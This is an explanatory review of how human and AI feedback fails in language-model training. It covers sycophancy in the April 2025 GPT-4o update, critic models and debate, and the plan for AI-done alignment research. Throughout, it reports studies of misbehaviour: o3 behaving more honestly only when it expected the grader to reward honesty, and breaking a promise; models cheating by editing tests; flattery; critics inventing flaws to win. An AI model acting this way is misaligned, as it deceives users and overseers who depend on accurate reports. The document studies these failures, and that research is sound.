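When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early version did, so it was not simply more dishonest. Its beliefs about the grader now made a difference of 78 points, up from 16 in the early version. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify a report, gave a similar result. In one example, the late version recalled that leadership treated broken commitments as failures, reasoned that its work was usually graded on whether the tests passed, and then made the promise and broke it.

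The researchers checked the method on two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one matter of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The researchers also trained three models, each to please a particular party, and the method usually identified that party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

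The o3 result comes from a single run, and fine-tuning on invented documents could have changed the models in ways the researchers did not check. The run also trained the model on outcomes rather than people's comparisons, so the result is not direct evidence about human raters. But it suggests a limit to what better raters can achieve. If a model behaves honestly because it expects a careful rater to check, its good ratings are weak evidence of how it will behave when it expects a careless rater or none.

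## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on user approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. The update's training included a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks that ChatGPT users give to answers. These raters were customers judging answers to their own questions, while the raters in most of the earlier cases were hired workers, researchers or other models.

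### The release and the withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week, and a fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

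Besides complimenting users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to the fuller account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several weighted reward signals, which measure things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

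A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on user feedback. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind overall. If the weights shift to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer is 0.2 points ahead, and training starts to favour flattery although neither signal has changed.

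OpenAI knew from its own records what it had added and how the tests had gone, but its explanation of the cause is an inference. It called this an "early assessment", wrote that the changes "may have played a part", and thought that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who with their newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report a firmer diagnosis. The teams concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was itself sycophantic, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged. The new signal in the April update therefore can't explain all of the flattery.

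### Why the tests did not stop it

The new version did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations, but none of the evaluations the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

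Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate people and opened an internal chat channel about sycophancy. If so, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called the release the wrong decision.

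OpenAI used user approval twice, first as a reward during training and then in the A/B test of the resulting model. If users reward flattery, the A/B test will favour a flattering model for the same reason that training produced one. The testers' impressions were the most independent evidence OpenAI had, but it gave them less weight than the quantitative results.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would block a release over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests looked good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to take hands-on testing more seriously, and planned an early trial that users could join to give feedback. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with answers that people like at first and regret later. But whether users return daily is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up,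 and according to the employees it had favoured the flattering version.

### Why approval favours agreement

Users can tell at once whether an answer is pleasant, but it is harder for them to tell whether it is true. They often ask because they don't know, and the results of bad advice may appear weeks after they rate it. The raters in the experiments on misleading answers had a few minutes and a passage to check the answers against, while a ChatGPT user may have neither.

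Researchers had evidence of the problem 18 months before the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Llama 2 had the largest drop in accuracy, 27%, when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

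To see whether human choices encouraged this, they analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how well each feature predicted which answer people preferred. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors, but no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

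Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to a brief correction 95% of the time. The comparison favored the agreeing answers, because the corrections gave no reasons and each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model usually preferred corrections that explained the mistake, although on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time. Human raters, who had not written the prompts and could not look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

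With this reward model, best-of-n selection reduced two forms of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased some forms. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain when sycophancy should rise or fall. If a prompt contains a false belief, light optimisation makes the model agree with it more often exactly when, among the answers the model already gives, those that agree have a higher average reward than those that correct the belief.

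If every agreeing answer scores g points more than every correction, and β is the weight of the KL penalty, ideal RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(g/β). With g equal to β, a model that agreed 20% of the time would agree 40% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%. Agreement is therefore hard to train into a model that almost always gives the correct answer. Raters can cause a shift towards agreement without sharing any particular false belief. If they favour answers that support whatever the user thinks, a reward model can learn to reward agreement from prompts on both sides of an issue.

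Shapira and colleagues measured how common this is with public reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first one, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Increasing n in best-of-n sampling made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief, but they did not test this. It would require a reliable way to detect both the agreement and the falsehood.

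They also conjecture that raters are more biased when they wrote the prompt themselves, as Llama 2's raters did and ChatGPT's users do, because they may believe the mistake in it.

### Measurements since the update

Agreement is often the right response, and early studies didn't always allow for this. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, labelled whether each user's claim was valid before judging the answers in three sets of human comparisons. The share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values across five countries.

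Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, so their votes are the closest of the three to a thumbs-up. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to differences in the raters and their task. Different prompts and models may also have contributed.

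Using AI raters doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. When the same researchers trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than when the instructions played those values down. They had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preference-based training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. The table gives the models' average sycophancy score at each stage.

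| Test | Text prediction only | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer under pressure | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flattery and evasion in personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning. However, other AI models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so the models may have learned some of the sycophancy by imitating responses that earlier raters had shaped. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Their result also doesn't rule out preference training as a cause of the problem with the GPT-4o update, because that comparison was between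 two versions of a model that had already had both kinds of training.

Memory can add to the effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models. OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

There are also signs that users like flattery only up to a point. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions in tasks such as investing and sharing money, some after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when that argument supported the person's initial leaning. The gap was 59 points for a version prompted to be more sycophantic, which people found less useful and less enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot's advice, though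 slanted, brought people with opposite leanings closer together, probably because it still contained useful information. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy over time.

That result seems to conflict with the A/B test in which users preferred the flattering GPT-4o. Both could be right, because the people in the experiment were assigned their decisions and their chatbot, while ChatGPT users bring their own hopes and problems. Measured sycophancy also depends on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that phrasing a user's view as a question instead of an assertion changes the result substantially, and that researchers rarely check their automated judges against human perception.

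### What a rating measures

The argument so far assumes that a rating records something the rater thinks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found cases where this is doubtful. In one, a user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help. The same person rated this exchange three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

The researchers looked at 44 cases in which a rater had scored identical content at least 15 points apart. They judged that in 25 the rater had no real preference, as with the greeting, and that in 14 the rater had probably formed a view on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers attributed four cases to carelessness or confusion and only one to a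 genuine but unsettled opinion. All 44 cases were inconsistent ratings, so these proportions don't show how common such ratings are overall.

Wording also affected the scores. Another rater gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, although both asked for essentially the same thing in different technical language.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of this inconsistency doesn't average out, because less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing them reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters weren't necessarily right, since someone who scores every prompt close to 100 will look very consistent. It is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model. The problem may be smaller when raters compare answers, but a thumbs-up rates a single answer, without instructions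 about what it should mean.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that stressful working conditions could also shift many raters' choices in the same direction.

### Whose judgement should count

Whether a rating is mistaken depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. Raters may extend the designers' judgement, in which case the designers can overrule any rating they disagree with. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority because of whom they represent, so that their choice gives the designers a reason to act, as a legislature's vote does.

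Coyne classes OpenAI's summarisation projects as extension, since the researchers wanted raters to judge as they would, and Anthropic's early assistant as evidence. Different questions call for different roles:

| Question | Role that Coyne recommends |
|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about facts |
| Is this expression offensive? | Evidence about community standards |
| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence of what customers like |
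| Should the chatbot take a position on a political controversy? | Authority |

Coyne leaves open whether confusion between these roles helps to explain sycophancy, but the GPT-4o update fits the idea well. A thumbs-up for a wrong dose is bad evidence, even if it is sincere. But if users have authority over how a chatbot treats them, their liking for warmth can't be an error in the same sense. Someone who shares a poem and wants encouragement instead of criticism may not be misinformed about anything. Coyne warns that leaving such choices to designers risks elitism and paternalism. Some users objected when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users felt they had lost a friend, and that OpenAI later let customers choose among several personalities.

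This is a good argument for giving users a say, but a weaker one for treating their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as votes. On Coyne's account, raters gain authority only if they represent the wider population and the designers have agreed to be bound by them, and even then their discretion has limits. Users who rate answers are self-selected, and nobody has told them that they are setting policy for hundreds of millions of others. Someone can enjoy each flattering answer and still not want a chatbot that flatters. To learn whether users want one, developers would have to ask them about the chatbot's general behaviour, which is closer to the "democratic feedback" that OpenAI said it was exploring.

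Coyne recommends rating each quality separately, with raters chosen and instructed for that quality. People able to check facts could then rate accuracy, and the designers or the public could rate tone. The developer would still have to decide how much each rating counts when a pleasing answer is less accurate, but Coyne points out that any single reward already contains such a decision, whether or not anyone made it deliberately.

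## Critic models that help raters find errors

Many of the failures described so far began when raters missed a mistake. Developers can try to prevent this by giving raters a critic, a model that reads an output and lists its flaws. Suppose a rater has to choose between two programs and can't see anything wrong with either. The critic lists possible problems in both, quoting the relevant lines. The rater checks each comment, ignores the wrong ones and chooses the program with the less serious problems. Training then uses this choice like any other. If critics make raters accurate enough, the policy can keep improving even when raters can no longer judge its outputs without help.

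The method assumes that checking a criticism is easier than finding it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that should open files only from a folder called /safedir, and that checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". A critic pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check. A rater could easily overlook this, but after reading the comment they can quickly see that "/safedir2" also begins with "/safedir".

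For some tasks, checking a criticism is no easier than judging the original answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of asking how to solve climate change. Checking a criticism of the answer may raise a complex economic question, and answering that may require predicting the effects of climate change. A critic also can't help with a flaw that it can't put into words. Even if a rater can check every comment, they can't tell from the comments whether the critic has missed a worse flaw.

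### What a critic is worth

Suppose raters pick the better output in 55% of pairs by themselves and in 70% with a critic. By the formulas for one round of selection, the correlation between judged and true quality rises from 0.16 to 0.59, and the gain from a best-of-2 round rises from 0.09σ to 0.33σ, where σ is the spread in quality. A 15-percentage-point increase in accuracy makes the gain almost four times as large because raters who are right 55% of the time do little better than guessing.

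Critics can also persuade raters of flaws that don't exist. Suppose the 70% comes about because in a third of pairs the critic finds a real flaw in the worse output, and the rater then always chooses correctly. In the other pairs the critic has no effect, and the rater is right 55% of the time. Now let the critic convince the rater of a false flaw in the better output in some of those other pairs, so that the rater always chooses wrongly:

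| Pairs decided by a false flaw | Pairs judged correctly | Gain from a best-of-2 round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.33σ |
| 20% | 59% | 0.16σ |
| 27% | 55% | 0.09σ |
| 40% | 48% | −0.04σ |

At 27%, the critic doesn't help raters, even though real flaws still decide more pairs than false ones do. Unaided raters were already right slightly more than half the time, so a false flaw is more likely to change a right choice to a wrong one than a real flaw is to change a wrong choice to a right one.

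Like raters' own mistakes, a critic's false reports of flaws do more damage if they follow a pattern. A critic that always flags some harmless feature will train the policy to avoid that feature. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones.

### The first large test

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. Raters looked for flaws in summaries, alone or with eight suggestions from the best model. Raters with suggestions found about 50% more flaws. They also gave the model's own summaries lower scores, averaging 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6.

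To check whether raters were simply accepting the critic's suggestions, the researchers asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% without it. The summaries' writers considered 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% for unassisted raters, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the others.

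The increase was largest for minor flaws, and the task was easy enough that people needed little help. Saunders and colleagues had first asked raters to compare outputs, but found this harder to work with. Their results therefore show that critics help people find flaws, which is only indirect evidence that critics would help people choose between outputs.

The researchers also asked whether models can explain all the flaws they recognise. They used two methods to choose the better of two answers from a model, and compared the quality of the chosen answers with the model's average. The first method used the model's estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. The second used the severity of the flaw that the model described in each answer, counting only criticisms that a person accepted as valid. For artificial tasks such as addition, a program checked the criticisms instead.

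Choosing an answer by either the model's own quality estimates or its criticisms gave better results than the average answer, except on tasks the model couldn't do at all. For summaries, the estimates worked better than the criticisms, by about the same margin in small and large models. The models could apparently detect some poor summaries without being able to describe what was wrong with them. The estimates also worked better for a logic puzzle, but the criticisms worked better for addition and reading comprehension. Criticisms can work better because someone else checks them, so a model can suggest a flaw even when it is unsure.

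Saunders and colleagues expected this difference to be hardest to remove on realistic tasks. For example, a model may identify a weak summary from its writing style without having a specific flaw to report.

### CriticGPT

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI built CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, to review programs written by ChatGPT. Training a critic on ordinary programs is difficult because raters may not know whether an obscure criticism is correct, or what the critic has missed. The researchers therefore asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, describe each bug as if they had found it in a review, and confirm that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

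The same contractors then ranked several criticisms of the altered program. The researchers had arranged for them to know what the bug was, so they could easily see which criticisms had caught it. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with ordinary RLHF, so it is also a product of preference-based training.

On programs with inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' criticisms to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time. On mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. But they made fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

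CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. A longer list of criticisms catches more real bugs but usually contains more false ones. The researchers controlled this balance by generating 28 candidate reviews and picking the one with the highest total of its reward score and a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus gave longer reviews. They didn't know which balance would produce the best training data, because finding out would have required collecting separate data and training a separate policy for each setting.

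Reviewers who started with CriticGPT's comments often deleted some and occasionally added their own. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, but more than reviews people wrote alone. Raters preferred these joint reviews to reviews written without CriticGPT 60% of the time.

The researchers also ran a version of the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked as flawless, most of which was not code. When the critic flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer and the criticism. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no criticism marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers to a similar degree. The comparison probably overstates the critic's value, since the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and some people may have believed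 false criticisms.

### Do raters choose better?

In preference-based training, a critic model is useful mainly if it helps raters pick the better output more often. McAleese and colleagues tested this with pairs of solutions to hard programming-contest problems. In each pair, one solution had passed the official tests and the other had failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and couldn't run the code. Seeing a criticism of each solution did not significantly improve their accuracy.

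Raters did slightly better on average with the critic, but the difference could have been due to chance. Jan Leike, who had managed the team, called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). The researchers suspected that the critic had too little computing power. They had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but the critic wrote only one criticism of each. They also used an early critic without the search procedure.

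A larger Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), found that the form of help matters. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for unaided people. The researchers let the fact-checker decide the cases where it was confident and studied how to help people with the 280 sentences where it was least confident.

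On these hard sentences, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Nine other groups each saw a different selection of the fact-checker's output. Only the group that saw the search results and quoted evidence, but no reasoning or verdict, did significantly better, at 73.3%. If raters' accuracy on pairs of outputs also rose by 4 percentage points, a best-of-2 round would gain about 17% more.

Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did much better than unaided raters when the fact-checker was right and significantly worse when it was wrong, so overall they gained little. The test was demanding because people got help only where the fact-checker was least reliable, which is also where they would most need to notice its mistakes.

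The benefit disappeared as raters gained practice. In a later round with the same pool, unaided accuracy over all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing evidence no longer helped on the hard sentences, and showing the full output with a verdict and a confidence score made raters less accurate. Training raters may therefore sometimes be a better use of money than giving them an assistant.

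Even so, dividing the work helped. In the earlier round, combining the fact-checker's confident verdicts with majority votes by raters who saw its evidence gave the correct answer for 91.3% of all sentences, better than either people or the fact-checker alone.

### Letting the other side reply

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a rater decides which is right. This is a variant of the critic approach, because each model criticizes the other. A rater who can't check a criticism directly can at least see how the other model responds to it.

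*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier experiments on debate gave mixed results. Short debates about reading passages did not help raters. In later experiments, debates helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the rater. Without this advantage, raters who read a debate did not consistently beat raters who answered the question directly. In Jain and colleagues' study, a single exchange of opposing arguments did not help either.

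Carro and colleagues tested debate on scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and one had to defend a false statement. People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Accuracy did not improve when a single model argued for one answer and people could question it.

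The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view of the topic, so there were many errors for debate to correct. Accuracy after the debate was still only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. Taking a weighted vote of several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

For AI raters, the results varied by model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests that a critic will help an AI rater only if the critic is better than the rater at telling right answers from wrong ones and the rater checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. How much better the critic was at checking answers than at producing them did not predict whether it helped.

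### Critics in training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could help a rater keep improving a model throughout training. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the rater. They used the correct answers only to measure progress. When the rater saw only the solutions, its approval kept rising, but the share of correct solutions peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

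In the other version, the model also learned to criticize its own solutions. The rater read the solution and the criticism and voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for many more steps. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Weakening the rater made it easier to fool, but letting the solver reply to the criticism offset this.

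Some of this stability may have come from slower training. The runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. But the higher peak is harder to explain this way, and the rater's judgements also stayed accurate for much longer.

In early runs without a word limit, the critic also learned to exploit the rater's preference for long arguments. Its criticisms grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem. This is the false-flaw failure, and training rewarded the critic for it. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain complicated mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think the players will probably fool the rater by default unless developers restrict them in some way.

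The Chinese company DeepSeek added a second critic to deal with false flaws. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to list the problems in a mathematical proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1, rewarding it for matching experts' scores. But the critic could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the problems. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported problems were real, and made the first critic's reward depend on this check too. The average quality score of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The second critic supplied these scores, so the first may partly have learned to write criticisms that the second rates highly.

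Experts first labelled the proofs unaided, then with the critic's suggestions. The researchers noticed that checking a reported problem was easier than finding one, and automated the labelling. The critic reviewed each new proof many times, and the second critic voted on whether the problems were real. If the votes upheld enough of the reviews that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no review found a real problem, the proof counted as correct. In the last two rounds, this process replaced all human labelling. The finished model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, although the study doesn't show how much of this was due to the critics.

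In both of these projects the critics mainly helped AI raters. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) announced that the company was starting to give critics like CriticGPT to the people who rate its training data. McAleese and colleagues thought the ideal test would compare a policy trained with assisted raters to one trained with unassisted raters, but it was too expensive for them to run.

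OpenAI has since made automated review a routine part of writing software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that the company trained as part of GPT-5-Codex, its programming model. It can search the whole codebase and run programs, and it reviews every proposed code change within OpenAI. Authors change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. To decide which comments are worth showing, the team weighs

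P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten, a comment is worth showing if it is more than 21% likely to be right. OpenAI would rather miss some bugs than annoy programmers so much that they ignore the reviewer. During training, however, it uses automated checks that catch as many mistakes as possible and accepts more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard against such checks may learn to write overly cautious or stylised answers.

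The same underlying model writes code and reviews it, so it could learn to make mistakes that it doesn't report. The researchers can't measure this directly, so they compared how often the reviewer's comments led to changes. The rate was 46% for code written entirely by the model and 53% for code written by people. As they reduced the reviewer's computing power, it started missing known bugs in the model's code sooner than those in human code. They still judged it similarly effective on both, and saw no sign that oversight was becoming meaningfully weaker.

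## The proposal that humans judge alignment research done by AI

Alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) proposed having AI do most of this research while people judge the results. The plan extended OpenAI's work on RLHF and critic models. If it works, the ratchet effect could improve alignment research beyond what its human judges could produce themselves.

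In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike described how the judging might work. A model reads a new paper and suggests what to do next, and a person considers whether the suggestion looks better than anything they could have thought of. The model gets its reward immediately, so training doesn't have to wait for the project to finish.

### What the plan assumes

Leike expected language models to become better than people at any research task that consists of reading and writing a limited amount of text. He also thought people would need to align only a system that does alignment research better than they do, which would then work on aligning its successor. The first system would not need internet access, lasting memory or goals of its own, and it could be slow and expensive because it would not have to compete with other products.

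The most disputed assumption is that evaluation is easier than generation, including in alignment research. Leike supports it with everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in. Shoppers can compare phones they could not build, and companies assess employees' work in much less time than it takes to do. Leike also cites the belief that P and NP differ.

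Nutritional supplements are one example of what happens when judging is hard. Buyers can't tell what a pill contains without laboratory equipment, and many supplements on sale are contaminated or don't do what they promise.

Academic research is the closest example to alignment research. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, may take over 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers together might spend 12 hours on it. When the conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees made the same decision 77% of the time. Leike found this impressive, given how much less effort went into reviewing.

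The figure is better than chance, but not by a wide margin, since two committees that reject most papers will agree on many of them anyway. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100. Two committees choosing at random would agree on about 63. If they agree on 77, each has accepted 11 or 12 papers that the other rejected, which is nearly half of its choices. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from the conference's trials in 2014 and 2021, where about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

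### Tasks that are easier to do than to check

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gave some exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than producing it. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures do follow the rule, since anyone can check one but only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

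John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that the general principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one comes from a biased selection of problems. The class NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is weak evidence about other problems. His counterexample is a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it halts.

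Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 backflip study, replies that judges can refuse answers they don't understand. If you ask for a program that halts and get one you can't follow, you can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Similarly, it takes precise instruments to tell whether a pile of sand is 6 inches tall or a millionth of an inch more, but you can ask for a taller pile.

Leike would apply the same rule to AI researchers. If a model writes code that depends on an intuition it can't justify, people should discard the code even though the intuition may be right. This wastes some good work, but it protects people from bad work as long as the bad work looks doubtful.

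### Flaws that nobody looks for

Wentworth worries mainly about flawed work that looks fine. In his view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are not expected to catch every mistake. If missing one carried the death penalty, he says, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answers that if making a mistake carried the death penalty, nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He thinks delegating work to AI requires only a reasonable chance of catching bad work.

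Wentworth and Christiano also disagree about software security. Wentworth argues that writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure, because a reviewer has to look everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place. Christiano accepts that finding the flaw is hard, but argues that other AI systems can do the searching and that a correct report of a flaw is usually easy to confirm. He looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that even laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out.

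Wentworth considers this weak evidence because people would rarely notice when they had failed to recognise a flaw. Christiano suggests looking for flaws that take 10 or 100 hours to confirm. In software, a reviewer who doubts that a flaw is real can ask for a working attack.

A lack of reported flaws doesn't prove that the work is sound, even if every reported flaw is easy to confirm. Leike gives the example of an attack in which someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant hidden behaviour in a model. A reviewer who has never heard of this attack would have no reason to check where the random numbers came from. If the code is too dangerous to run, rewriting it could be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

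In the talk, Leike acknowledged that AI would have an incentive to produce alignment proposals that look good but have a fundamental flaw. AI assistants could help find such flaws, but people would need to know which tasks they could trust the assistants with. He called this one of the core difficulties.

### Sound arguments and convincing ones

Leike points out that people already rely on being able to judge alignment research. If they couldn't, someone who solved alignment would be unable to convince anyone else. Critics reply that the usual danger is that people accept informal arguments too easily. Human researchers' mistakes are also mostly accidental, whereas training an AI for approval selects for mistakes that reviewers miss.

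Cryptography offers some support for the critics, although Christiano thinks it is clearly easier to recognise a good cipher than to invent one. One critic roughly guesses that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took only about a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning how to judge ciphers, and researchers still had no proof that AES was secure. Working out exactly what to check for may therefore be harder than producing a good answer afterwards.

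Another objection is that many more proposals look good than are good, so an AI that searches only for approval will probably find a bad one. Christiano replies that this would apply equally to human researchers, and that it leaves out how good the reviewers are. He expects fooling people to be easier than doing good work when reviews are short, but he expects good work to soon become easier as reviews get longer and involve well-informed critics.

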